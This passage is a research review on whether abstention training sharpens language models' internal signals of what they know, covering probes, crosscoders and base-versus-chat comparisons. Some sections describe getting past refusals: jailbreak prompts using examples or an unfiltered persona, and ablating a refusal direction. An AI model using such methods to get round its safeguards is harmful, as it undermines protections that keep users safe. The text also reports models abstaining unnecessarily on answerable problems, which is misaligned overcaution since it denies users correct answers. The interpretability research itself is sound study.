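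In their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues regard invented answers as the natural behaviour of a model trained to continue text, and attribute the tendency to abstain to fine-tuning. The link between the "can't answer" features and the conversation format fits this view, because base models see few conversations in that format. The informal replication in base Gemma 2 2B also found no default towards abstention, although it used unfinished sentences, which do not prompt a model to decline. However, Lindsey and colleagues produced Claude's "base model" reply about Batkin by removing the conversation format from the finished model. They did not test the weights from before post-training, so they could not measure whether post-training had made the "known entity" features better at separating familiar names from unfamiliar ones.

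Their work on harmful requests comes closer to a before-and-after comparison. Feature dictionaries trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features, and the researchers suggest that fine-tuning combined existing features for particular kinds of harm into a new, general feature for harmful requests. If abstention developed in a similar way, post-training would have changed the readout, reusing the recognition of names and creating new "can't answer" features that depend on it. The researchers did not test this.

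Che and Li report AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.745 for the two published latents in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, but neither they nor Ferrando and colleagues give the corresponding values for the base version. A direct comparison would test both models on the same names, using each model's own answers to decide which names count as known. It would also need to look beyond these two latents, because post-training could improve the signal along directions that a dictionary trained on the base model represents poorly. One way to look for such changes is to train dictionaries on both models at once.

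## Probe studies before abstention training: what the signal tracks

The intervention experiments mostly concerned whether models recognize names, and recognizing a name does not guarantee a right answer. Whether abstention training sharpens the signal therefore depends on which signal we mean. Probe studies of models without such training, apart from any their developers included in post-training, show what signal was already there and how much room it had to improve.

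Take a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", an example from *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* by Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025). A probe on the activations behind that answer could pick up any of four things:

- Familiarity of the name: whether the model recognises Obama, which it does.
- Ease of recall: how strongly the name brings up an answer. Obama and Chicago often appear together in pretraining text, so "Chicago" comes easily.
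- Correctness: whether the answer is right. It is wrong, because Obama was born in Honolulu.
- Surface features: properties of the visible text, such as the length or wording of the question, or the form of the answer.

Fame, ease of recall and correctness are correlated on most questions. Pretraining text contains more facts about famous people, and the model recalls those facts more easily and answers correctly more often. A probe trained to predict correctness can therefore score well while tracking fame or ease of recall instead, and the difference appears only on questions like the one about Obama.

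### Early evidence that models track what they know

Kadavath and colleagues (2022) showed that models can largely predict whether they know the answer to a question. Slobodkin and colleagues (2023) studied questions paired with a passage that doesn't contain the answer. They found that the model's activations often indicate that the answer is missing, even when the model answers anyway. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad and colleagues (2025) found that information about truthfulness is strongest at the tokens that state the exact answer. They also found that a model's activations sometimes encode the right answer while it writes a wrong one.

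These results are less alike than they look. A model can detect that a passage lacks the answer from the passage alone, without tracking the limits of its own knowledge. The exact-answer tokens exist only once the model has started to answer, but a model usually has to decide whether to abstain before then. Orgad's probes also failed to generalise across datasets, as Brzezinka (2026) notes in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*. A probe that detected correctness itself should have generalised better.

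### Recognising an answer the model never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave the idea of hidden knowledge a precise definition. For each question, they form every possible pair of one correct and one plausible but incorrect answer. They then choose a scoring method, which uses the model to rate how likely an answer is to be right. The model's knowledge of the fact, relative to that method, is

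*K* = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) ÷ (all pairs)

*K* is 1 when a scoring method ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one. External methods use only the model's output probabilities, while internal methods can also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal method gives a clearly higher average *K* than every external method.

The researchers tested the chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each model answered each question 1,000 times, and a language model graded the answers. If the model never produced the reference answer, the researchers added it to the candidate answers. The internal method was a linear probe on the activations for a question together with a candidate answer. The external methods were the probability of generating the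 answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct.

The probe gave a higher *K* than every external method in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" only 0.012. The researchers paired each of two correct answers with each of four incorrect ones. The generation probability ranked three of the eight pairs correctly, the "True" score ranked five, and the probe ranked all eight. Gemma never produced the full answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts.

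For 56% of questions, all 1,000 of the model's answers were wrong. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every incorrect one even though the model had never produced it. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter test that also required the model to give that answer a probability below 1%.

Models could answer more accurately if they could access this knowledge. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the researchers added the reference answer to sample sets that lacked it, accuracy rose to 32.0%.

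Hidden knowledge matters less for abstention, however, than these figures suggest. *K* compares answers to the same question, but deciding when to abstain requires comparing different questions. In the Volvo example, the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first but gave it a score of only 0.465, so a rule that answered only above 0.5 would still have abstained. A model should also abstain when it recognises a right answer but never produces it, because the answer it would give is wrong. Counting such questions as known would teach the model to answer them.

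Gekhman and colleagues also warn that a probe trained to classify single statements as true or false may detect uncertainty instead of knowledge, since a model can encode that an answer is wrong without encoding the right one. This is a weakness for their purposes, but detecting uncertainty is enough for abstention.

### Answers that can be decoded but are not selected

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for the right answer in a model's internal computation when the model answers incorrectly. They tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 500 factual questions from PopQA. The figures here come from a revised version of the paper, which corrects an error in how the researchers had read the final layer.

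Their simplest tool was the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to a middle layer, as if the computation ended there. They counted the right answer as readable if its first token outscored the first tokens of up to eight other answers of the same type, such as other birthplaces. They repeated the test with a probe and one other reader, both fitted to separate questions.

Depending on the model, the logit lens recovered the right answer in 23.2% to 41.8% of failures, and the probe in 27.2% to 30.8%. A control probe, trained with randomly chosen answers marked as correct, succeeded in 10.0% to 14.9%, close to the 11% expected from guessing among nine candidates. The readers often gave different results about which failures were readable, and all three agreed on only 9.8% to 16.0%, so whether a model appears to have the answer depends heavily on which reader is used.

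The model selects the token with the highest logit, the raw score before conversion into a probability. Ruscio and Thompson call the difference between the right token's logit and its strongest competitor's the selection margin. In each failure, they edited the final activations so that the support for the right answer matched the typical level in the model's successes. The model then ranked the right first token highest in 83.0% to 92.2% of failures, compared with at most 0.6% for a random edit of the same size. But when the model wrote the rest of the answer, the full answer was right in only 30.5% to 38.0% of failures.

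The edit requires knowing the right answer, so it cannot be used as a correction method. Readable answers were also no closer to being selected. When the researchers matched each readable failure with an unreadable one that had a similar margin, the edit repaired the readable failures less often in all eight models, by 6.8 to 16.3 percentage points. The difference was statistically clear in five models.

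Another experiment bears more directly on abstention. The researchers looked for pairs of prompts that asked for the same fact in different formats, where the model answered one correctly and the other incorrectly. They found 18 to 45 pairs per model. They then copied the activations entering the last quarter of the layers from the successful prompt into the failing one. This recovered the right first token in 55.6% to 88.9% of cases, compared with at most 12.0% when the activations came from a different question.

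How easily a model recalls a fact depends on how the question is phrased. A tester who labels a fact as known after trying one phrasing may be wrong about the next, which may make the probe look less accurate than it is.

### Recognising a name and answering correctly about it

Brzezinka separated familiarity from correctness in Bielik, a family of Polish language models. The study tested four chat versions, with 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters, on the names of athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each category had 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones that sound Polish, such as "Roman Lewandowicz". Each prompt was a question about who or what the entity was, and the probe used the activations at the prompt's last token.

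On athletes, a linear probe separated famous from invented names with an AUROC between 0.990 and 1.000 at every model size. It separated famous from obscure real names with an AUROC of at least 0.998, so the result does not depend on invented names looking odd. Even a score that requires no training separated the groups well. For the activations *a*ᵢ of the neurons in one layer, the score is

IPR = Σ *p*ᵢ², where *p*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ² / Σ *a*ⱼ²

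This score is 1 if a single neuron accounts for all the activity and 1/*n* if *n* neurons share it equally. The better of this score and a related entropy measure separated famous athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.946 to 0.984.

The smallest model thus recognised famous athletes almost perfectly, but it could give little correct information about them. Brzezinka sampled five answers per famous athlete and had another language model grade them. When all five had to be correct, the four models, from smallest to largest, succeeded on 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 athletes. Some answers failed only because the length limit cut them off. A more lenient standard raised the counts to 6, 16, 24 and 33. Wrong answers typically identified the athlete correctly but added an invented achievement, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski.

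Brzezinka then tried to tell right from wrong answers among the famous athletes alone, which was much harder. The probe's AUROC was 0.929 for the 11-billion-parameter model, but that model answered correctly for 33 athletes and wrongly for only 9. The smallest model had the most even split between right and wrong answers, and the probe's AUROC there was 0.584, below the 0.677 that a probe trained on shuffled labels reached on the same names.

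A meaningless probe can score well above 0.5 because the researcher tests every layer and keeps the best result. In the larger comparison of famous and invented names, Brzezinka repeated this search 1,000 times with shuffled labels. In one run out of 20, the best layer scored at least 0.72 to 0.74. The small-sample scores in the 0.70s that are common in this literature are therefore weak evidence of a signal.

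Semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning, seemed to do better on correctness, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.87, but Brzezinka calculated those values over all 126 athletes, including the obscure and invented ones, so part of the score may again come from familiarity. The comparison does not show that sampling detects an invented championship in an answer about Lewandowski.

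The models' near-perfect familiarity signal almost never led them to refuse or hedge. Of 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of them on obscure or invented names, two were refusals and one was hedged. Abstention training could achieve a great deal here without sharpening the signal, because the activations already contain the information that separates Lewandowski from Lewandowicz. An experiment on famous and invented names could not show sharpening, because the score for separating them is already 1.000.

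### Errors that come from real associations

Cheang and colleagues separated ease of recall from correctness on 12,293 incomplete sentences built from Wikidata. They sorted the errors of LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B by whether the model had drawn on the name in the sentence. They blocked the flow of information from the name to later tokens and measured the change in next-token probabilities with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between probability distributions. If the change was greater than the average for correct answers, they classified the error as associated, as when a model gives Chicago as Obama's birthplace. They classified other errors as unassociated, such as naming a plausible city for someone the model knows nothing about.

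In LLaMA, 3,506 answers were correct, 1,406 were associated errors and 7,381 were unassociated errors. Associated errors produced activations similar to those for correct answers. Activations at the name were about as large in both cases, and slightly smaller for unassociated errors. By layer 25, activations at the end of the prompt differed more between questions for correct answers and associated errors (average cosine similarity of about 0.2) than for unassociated errors (about 0.5). When the name contributes little information, the features that all the prompts share dominate those activations.

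This explains why detection works well on unassociated errors and poorly on associated ones. A probe on the activations at the last token separated correct answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.93 in LLaMA and 0.92 in Mistral, but from associated errors with only 0.69 and 0.63. The probability the model assigned to its own answer did no better than guessing on associated errors, at 0.49 and 0.46, because the model is as confident in them as it is in correct answers. Methods that check whether repeated answers agree also did poorly on associated errors. The table compares these results with those for Bielik.

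| What the probe had to separate | Models | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Famous from invented athletes | Bielik, four sizes | 0.990–1.000 |
| Famous from obscure real athletes | Bielik, four sizes | 0.998–1.000 |
| Correct answers from unassociated errors | LLaMA-3-8B; Mistral-7B | 0.93; 0.92 |
| Correct answers from associated errors | LLaMA-3-8B; Mistral-7B | 0.69; 0.63 |
| Correct from wrong answers about famous athletes | Bielik, eight comparisons with at least eight athletes on each side | 0.58–0.93 |

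Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether the result is true. Their sorting method exaggerates the contrast somewhat. It labels an error "associated" when information from the name matters as much as it does in correct answers, so a probe on that flow of information should have trouble telling the two apart. The measurements at the name and at the last token are more independent evidence. An AUROC of 0.69 is also better than guessing, so there may be a weak signal of correctness. The last-token probe used only the final layer, and the middle layers may hold more of that signal.

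The researchers also tested whether a model could learn to abstain on each kind of error. They fine-tuned LLaMA on 1,000 unassociated errors paired with refusals and 1,000 correct answers left unchanged. On new questions, the model declined 82% of those where it had made unassociated errors, 28% of those where it had made associated errors, and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. Its refusals separated unassociated errors from correct answers by about 1.5 standard deviations (*d′*), and associated errors from correct answers by about zero. Training directly on associated errors raised the refusal rate on new ones to only 33%.

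### How much the visible text explains

A probe's score means little if a predictor with no access to the model's internals can match it. Cheang and colleagues predicted unassociated errors in LLaMA from the monthly visits to an entity's Wikipedia page with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.91 to 0.93 for the probes, so most of what the probes detected in these errors could be predicted from page visits.

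The wording of a question can also affect a probe. Brzezinka trained probes on one kind of entity and tested them on another. They transferred almost perfectly between athletes, writers and musicians, but probes trained on cities had an AUROC as low as 0.637 on athletes. The prompts for cities began with the Polish for "What is", while the others began with "Who is". When Brzezinka gave cities and writers the same opening, probes trained on writers separated famous from invented cities with an AUROC of at least 0.999. In the larger models, probes trained on cities still did less well on writers, at about 0.82.

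Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, made the strongest case against the usual design. They asked models to write the conclusion of a logical argument, had two other language models grade the results, and trained probes to predict the grades. A classifier that used only 10 features of the written answer, such as its length, format and completeness, did better than the probes. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the classifier scored 0.947 under strict grading and 0.970 under lenient grading, compared with 0.818 and 0.837 for the probes. The classifier did well because the models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which are easy to detect from the text.

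Probing before the answer did not help. On new kinds of argument, four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted correctness better than any probe. Keyword grading made the probes look better than they were because it partly measured the answer's form, which the activations also reflect.

The critique applies unevenly to factual questions. "Chicago" and "Honolulu" are both city names of ordinary length, so the form of the answer reveals little about which is right. The difficulty of the question is a more serious alternative explanation for the signal, since anyone can recognize an obscure name in the question.

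Villuri and colleagues propose closing the output channel, which means choosing a task where the form of the reply carries no information. They gave models the premises of an argument and a possible conclusion, and asked them to answer only YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half contained a single change that made them invalid. They trained each probe on 29 argument structures and tested it on the thirtieth.

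Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, answered YES every time it was asked whether a conclusion was valid, so it was right exactly half the time. A probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. That would ordinarily count as strong evidence of concealed knowledge, but the margin, the model's logit for YES minus its logit for NO, also separated them with an AUROC of 0.887 without any training. The margins were all positive, about 4.6 standard deviations above the threshold at which the model would switch to NO. Moving that threshold with one fitted number raised accuracy from 50.0% to 81.0%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt did almost the same, because it shifted the margins toward the threshold while largely preserving their order.

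Only a probe could recover the part of the signal that accounts for the difference between 0.964 and 0.887. That difference fell to about 0.01 in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models.

Some of the probe's success came from the conclusion alone. It still scored 0.817 with the premises removed, because a changed conclusion often sounds less plausible. To rule this out, the researchers built a second task in which a candidate states where an ant ends up after a series of moves on a grid. Every false position was the true endpoint of another path, and a probe that saw only the position scored 0.500. On short paths the probe beat the margin, 0.704 to 0.587. On longer paths both were close to guessing, so the method doesn't find hidden knowledge when the model hasn't computed the answer.

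Villuri and colleagues suggest that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge was already present in the output probabilities. This cannot fully explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues, because their *K* depends only on the order of the scores, which a misplaced threshold doesn't change. Their gap may have other causes, such as the difference between recalling a name and checking a deduction. In both studies, the size of the gap depends on how hard the researcher works to extract information from the output. Llama's gap was only 14% largely because the "True" score did so well.

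### What an abstaining model needs

To decide whether to abstain, a model needs to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Familiarity shows only whether the name appeared in its training data. Ease of recall is a better signal, because an answer that the model does not readily recall from the name is usually made up. Surface features can improve the decision on average, since long arguments and obscure subjects are harder, but they cannot distinguish between two equally obscure players when the model knows the birthplace of only one. The ability to recognise a right answer does not help the model decide if it never produces that answer.

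Cheang's counts show how much ease of recall alone could help a model abstain. Suppose a signal identified every unassociated error in LLaMA but could not distinguish associated errors from correct answers. A model that used it to abstain would cut its wrong answers from 8,787 to 1,406 and keep all 3,506 correct ones, but 29% of its remaining answers would still be wrong. Changing the threshold could not reduce that share, because a higher one would remove right and wrong answers in equal proportion.

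The overall AUROC would be high even though the signal contains no information about truth beyond what recall provides. Unassociated errors make up 84% of all errors and always rank below correct answers, while each associated error has an even chance of ranking below a correct answer. The AUROC is therefore 0.84 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.92.

The AUROC also depends on which questions the tester chooses. Among the least popular third of subjects by Wikipedia visits, 5% of LLaMA's answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. Among the most popular, the shares were 52%, 14% and 34%. The same hypothetical signal would have an AUROC of about 0.99 on the obscure subjects and 0.85 on the popular ones. If a probe scored higher after abstention training on a set with more obscure names, that would not show that training had sharpened the signal. Even if the set stayed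 the same, the probe might only have become better at detecting when the model recalled nothing about the subject.

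## Comparisons of base models with their post-trained versions

Developers of open models often release both the base model and the post-trained one, so researchers can compare their activations without training anything themselves. These comparisons can show which internal patterns survived post-training and which are new, but they are weaker evidence about what caused the changes. Most published comparisons concern facts, truth or harmful requests, so they bear on abstention only indirectly.

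### Where facts are stored and how truth is represented

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They also included a third version of each, which other researchers had made from the base model by supervised fine-tuning alone. To find where each model stores facts, they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. The model judges a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and a false one that differs only in the city, such as "The city of Seattle is in France". The researchers then copy the activations at one layer and one token from the true statement into the false one. The score for that position is

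log [*P*(TRUE) / *P*(FALSE)]

measured after the replacement. A high score means that the position carries information that decides the answer.

The researchers averaged the scores over many pairs to get a map of the important layers and tokens for each model. Across seven sets of statements, base Llama's map correlated with the chat version's at 0.981 to 0.998 and with the supervised version's at 0.979 to 0.998. One set contained facts from the supervised training data, so the result also holds for facts that post-training had covered. The correlations between base and chat Mistral were all above 0.98. The supervised version of Mistral had one correlation of −0.08, for negated statements about Spanish words. It tended to call false statements true on that set, so almost any replacement seemed to work.

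These correlations show that the same positions matter, but the strength of their effects may have changed. The researchers rescaled each map to the model's own range and set the lower half of that range to zero, so the map would look the same even if post-training had doubled the effect of every position.

Copying activations from one model to the other tests whether both represent facts in the same way. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but the reverse often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training leaves the base model's representations of facts usable and also creates new ones.

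The researchers then looked for a truthfulness direction, the difference between a model's average activations for true and false statements. The directions for the base, supervised and chat versions of Llama had high cosine similarity. They used the direction *t* as the weights of a linear probe, which classified a statement with activations *h* as true if σ(*h*·*t*) was above one half. They built the direction from five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth.

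Researchers could then apply the base model's probe unchanged to the chat model (a frozen probe) or fit the probe again on the activations of the model they are testing (a refitted probe). The table shows the percentage of statements that each probe classified correctly for Llama.

| Statements about | Base probe on base model | Base probe on chat model (frozen) | Chat probe on chat model (refitted) |
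|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1 | 95.9 | 94.7 |
| Spanish words | 97.2 | 98.9 | 95.2 |
| Inventors | 92.7 | 92.2 | 88.7 |
| Classes of animals | 97.2 | 96.5 | 98.8 |
| Chemical symbols | 92.0 | 95.1 | 96.2 |
| Scientific facts | 77.1 | 80.9 | 82.5 |
| Average | 89.5 | 93.2 | 92.7 |

The frozen probe did about as well as the refitted one, and better on three of the six sets. In Mistral, the frozen probe was between 0.2 points worse and 4.7 points better. The direction also worked for steering when Du and colleagues added or subtracted it to flip the model's judgment. They scored the effect from 0 (none) to 1 (a complete flip). In chat Llama, the base model's direction scored 0.66 to 0.90 and the chat model's own scored 0.62 to 0.88.

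The first two columns are more relevant to signal sharpening than the last two, whose similarity the paper emphasizes. The same probe was right on 89.5% of statements in the base model and 93.2% in the chat model. Most of the gain comes from the statements about cities, and without them it is 1.5 points. The gain could mean that post-training moved true and false statements further apart along the probe's direction. But the probe has a fixed cutoff, so its accuracy can also rise if all the scores shift together. An AUROC for each column would distinguish these explanations.

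Even a clear gain would be in a different signal from the one needed for abstention. The probe detects whether a statement is true, and it returns an answer even for a city the model has never encountered. Abstention requires a signal that separates the cities the model can locate from those it can't. None of the experiments sorted the facts by whether the model knew them.

Du and colleagues also studied entropy neurons, which make a model more or less confident without changing which next token it ranks highest. The base and post-trained models had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar properties. The researchers conclude that these neurons can't explain why post-training changes a model's confidence, and leave the cause open.

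### Refusal of harmful requests

The same paper found a much larger change in how models refuse. The researchers calculated the difference between the average activations for 128 harmful requests and 128 harmless ones at every layer and token position, and used the most effective of these differences as the refusal direction. The base model's direction had very low cosine similarity with the directions of the two post-trained versions.

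To test transfer, the researchers took refusal directions from all three versions of Llama and used them in the chat model. They removed each direction while the model processed harmful requests and added it for harmless ones. A reply counted as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I can't" or "I am sorry".

| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
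|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Chat model | 1% | 100% |
| Supervised version | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction had almost no effect on the chat model, but adding it to the supervised version raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 85%. Removing it from the supervised version had no effect, but even removing that version's own direction left 79% of harmful requests refused. The base model already refused 21% of harmful requests, so post-training strengthened and changed an existing behaviour. Du and colleagues report that a chat model's direction does transfer to its base model.

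We can't assume this result holds for abstention. The text of a request usually shows whether it is harmful, but whether a question like "Where was this player born?" is easy or impossible depends on the model. The limited evidence on abstention suggests the opposite result, since steering with latents found in a base model changed how often its chat version abstained.

The interventions in the two experiments also targeted different stages of the computation. Ferrando and colleagues chose latents that respond to names, without considering how the model replied. Du and colleagues chose the direction that best controlled refusal, so it probably combines recognition of harm with the decision to refuse. Post-training could add a new decision that uses an existing signal, and comparing this combined direction between models would not show which part had changed. A closer equivalent for abstention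 would derive a direction from the difference between known and unknown questions in each model, then test whether it both distinguishes those questions and controls abstention.

### Answers that remain behind a refusal

When a post-trained model declines to answer, the information behind the answer may still be in its activations. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, tested this on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Yi-6B. They asked for numbers that the models tended to refuse to give because the question was sensitive or the answer was uncertain, such as the average IQ of people in an occupation. They wanted only to predict what the model would say and did not treat any of the answers as true.

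The researchers first obtained the refused answers with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a refusal. One jailbreak gave the model five example questions with answers, and the other asked it to play an unfiltered character. They then gave the model an unrelated prompt, "This document describes" followed by the name of a country, occupation, political figure or invented person. They used a linear probe on the activations at the last token to predict the number the jailbroken model had given for that name. For countries' average IQ, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the jailbroken model's answers was above 0.8 in all three models.

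The comparison with base models used new probes, fitted on each base model's activations and its own answers, which needed no jailbreak. These probes were then applied unchanged to the chat model. For many attributes of countries and occupations, they predicted the chat model's jailbroken answers about as well as probes fitted on the chat model itself. They often did poorly for political figures and invented people, though the chat model's own probes often did poorly in those cases too.

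Shrivastava and Holtzman interpret the successful cases as evidence that instruction tuning suppresses answers without erasing the representations behind them. The earlier experiment that blocked the words "I don't know" supports a similar conclusion, because a model that had learned to refuse questions about capitals still got most of them right when forced to answer. However, the questions about capitals had correct answers, while a probe that predicts a made-up IQ has decoded an association rather than a fact, possibly by using something as general as a country's wealth.

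The study therefore supports the claim that the answer a model would have given persists after abstention training. Whether the model can tell that the answer is reliable is a separate question. A wrong answer can remain as easy to decode as a right one, so finding an answer behind an "I don't know" doesn't show that the model was wrong to abstain.

### One dictionary for two models

The comparisons so far began with a concept that the researchers had chosen in advance. A crosscoder can look for differences without such a choice. It works like a sparse autoencoder, but it learns a single dictionary for the activations of two models at once. For each input, latent *j* has one activity, *f*ⱼ, and two directions, one per model. The crosscoder rebuilds the two sets of activations as

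*h*(base) ≈ Σ *f*ⱼ *d*ⱼ(base) + *b*(base)  and  *h*(chat) ≈ Σ *f*ⱼ *d*ⱼ(chat) + *b*(chat)

where the *b* terms are constants. If a concept exists only in the chat model, its direction in the base model should shrink to nearly zero. Researchers measure this by comparing the lengths of the two directions:

Δ = ½ [1 + (‖*d*(chat)‖ − ‖*d*(base)‖) / max(‖*d*(chat)‖, ‖*d*(base)‖)]

Δ is 0.5 when a latent's base and chat directions are equally long. A latent counts as chat-only if Δ is at least 0.9, meaning its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction.

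Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that this measure can make old concepts look new. The original crosscoders keep most latents inactive through an L1 penalty, which charges each latent *f*ⱼ(‖*d*ⱼ(base)‖ + ‖*d*ⱼ(chat)‖). The penalty causes two errors:

- Complete shrinkage: a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model. The penalty pushes the short base direction all the way to zero, so the concept appears to be missing there.
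- Latent decoupling: the crosscoder represents one shared concept with a chat-only latent and one or more other latents for the base model. If both directions have length 1, a single shared latent costs 2*f*, and two separate latents also cost *f* + *f* = 2*f*. The penalty gives no reason to prefer the shared latent.

To detect these errors, the researchers measured how well each supposedly chat-only latent explained the base model's activations. They calculated the multiplier that best fit the latent to the base activations and divided it by the corresponding multiplier for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both.

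They applied this test to layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, the same layer that contains the known-name latent from the steering experiments. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents, but 67.1% of them had ratios above 0.6 and so were largely shared. A second crosscoder used BatchTopK, which drops the L1 penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the most active latents. Splitting a shared concept in two takes two of those places, so this method favors keeping it whole. The BatchTopK crosscoder had 134 chat-only latents, and only one failed the test. In Llama 3.1 8B, 49.5% of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents failed, compared with 13.4% for BatchTopK.

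An early crosscoder study of abstention could therefore have reported a new "I don't know" concept that the base model already had. The BatchTopK results are a safer guide, and several of the chat-only latents in Gemma do concern missing or false information:

| Latent | When it is active | Share of activations on chat-format tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 14350 | The user states something false | 16% |
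| 62019 | The user states something false | 48% |
| 58070 | The user's request leaves out necessary information | 25% |
| 6583 | The model lacks access to the information requested | 39% |

The last three have the highest Δ values of all 134 chat-only latents, so by this measure they are among the clearest additions from chat training. Latent 6583 is the most closely related to abstention. It is active on "What is the current Gold price?" and on a question about how the Giants baseball team had played the day before, but not on "What determines the current Gold price?" or "Who are the Giants?".

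Those examples suggest a narrower concept than ignorance in general. A model can't know yesterday's score, even for a famous team, and it can often recognise such a question from its wording and type. But whether it knows an obscure player's birthplace depends on what it learned in pretraining. The published examples for latent 6583 don't include questions of that kind, so they don't show whether the latent is active for facts the model never learned.

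### Causal tests of the chat-only latents

Minder and colleagues tested whether large groups of chat-only latents affect the chat model's replies. They ran text through the base model up to layer 13, added the chat-model contributions of a chosen set of latents, and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then compared the resulting next-token probabilities with those of the unaltered chat model using KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

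Using the crosscoder's full set of latents removed 78% of the divergence over tokens 2 to 10 of the reply and 59% over the whole reply. The researchers also ranked the 3,176 latents with the highest Δ in the BatchTopK crosscoder and split them in half. Over the same early tokens, the more chat-specific half removed 50% of the divergence and the other half 6%. Much of the effect depended on the tokens that mark conversation turns. Using the chat model's activations at only those tokens worked about as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the latents.

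The researchers steered the model individually with two latents, one linked to harmful requests and the other to stereotypes. When steered with the first and asked how to make cheese, the model said it could not provide instructions, then gave some general information. The researchers did not report steering individually with the latents for false information, missing information or knowledge boundaries. The evidence for what those latents do comes from the texts that activate them and from the group experiment, so their individual effect on abstention is unknown.

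The researchers also acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept learned in chat training from an existing one that has become active on different inputs. This limits what a latent such as 6583 can show about abstention. Post-training might have created a new detector for unavailable information, which would be a form of signal sharpening, or connected an older representation of missing information to the end of the user's message, which would be closer to a change in the readout. Either could appear as a chat-only latent.

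The opposite error, missing a real change, could occur among the shared latents. The BatchTopK crosscoder classified more than 62,000 latents as shared, and Minder and colleagues left these mostly unexplored. Δ depends only on the lengths of a latent's two directions, so a name-recognition latent would count as shared even if it separated known from unknown names better after post-training.

Crosscoders can also miss small changes. The BatchTopK crosscoder found no latents specific to a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had received extra reinforcement learning on reasoning, or to a version of Gemma fine-tuned on medical text. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) explain that crosscoders learn mainly by reconstructing activations accurately, and a rare change adds little to the total error even if it has a large effect on behaviour. Their version adds a term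 that trains a reserved group of latents to predict the difference between the two models' activations. In ten narrowly fine-tuned models, it found latents that could induce or suppress the trained behaviour, which existing crosscoders did not find reliably.

Abstention training can be narrow in the same way, so if a standard crosscoder found no new latents, that would be weak evidence that the signal stayed the same. Kassem and colleagues also steer the base model with each direction they find, to check whether it could already produce the behaviour before fine-tuning. The same check would be useful for an abstention latent.

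### Offering an "Unknown" option

In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied abstention directly. The figures here come from a revision of the paper that covers models released in 2026. Their main test used logic problems in which a model decides whether a conclusion is true or false given some premises, and every problem had a definite answer. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, three commercial models chose it on 34.5% of problems on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Replacing "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean" had a similar effect, and one model's output described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

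The researchers then removed the option to abstain and gave the models the problems on which they had abstained. The models were right about 66% of the time, which Ling and colleagues take as evidence that they had been able to answer. But guessing is right half the time. If a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the problems and guesses the rest, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so 66% corresponds to knowing about a third of them. Accuracy on all the problems was 79%, which corresponds to nearly 60%. The models abstained too often, but they abstained more on problems they found difficult.

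The researchers compared three versions of the open model Olmo-3-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model. They asked for one-word answers and used the logit lens to read the probability of "Unknown" at each layer, with and without that option in the prompt. Offering the option raised the probability mainly in the late layers. The increase was largest in the supervised version, smaller in the base model and smallest in the reinforcement learning version.

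This pattern resembles a change in the readout, since the effect appears near the point where the model chooses its reply. This interpretation is also supported by a separate classifier, which found that in 40.6% of the commercial models' unnecessary abstentions, the written reasoning had reached the correct answer before the model chose "Unknown". However, the classifier misclassified the conclusion of about a third of the reasoning texts even when the models had no "Unknown" option.

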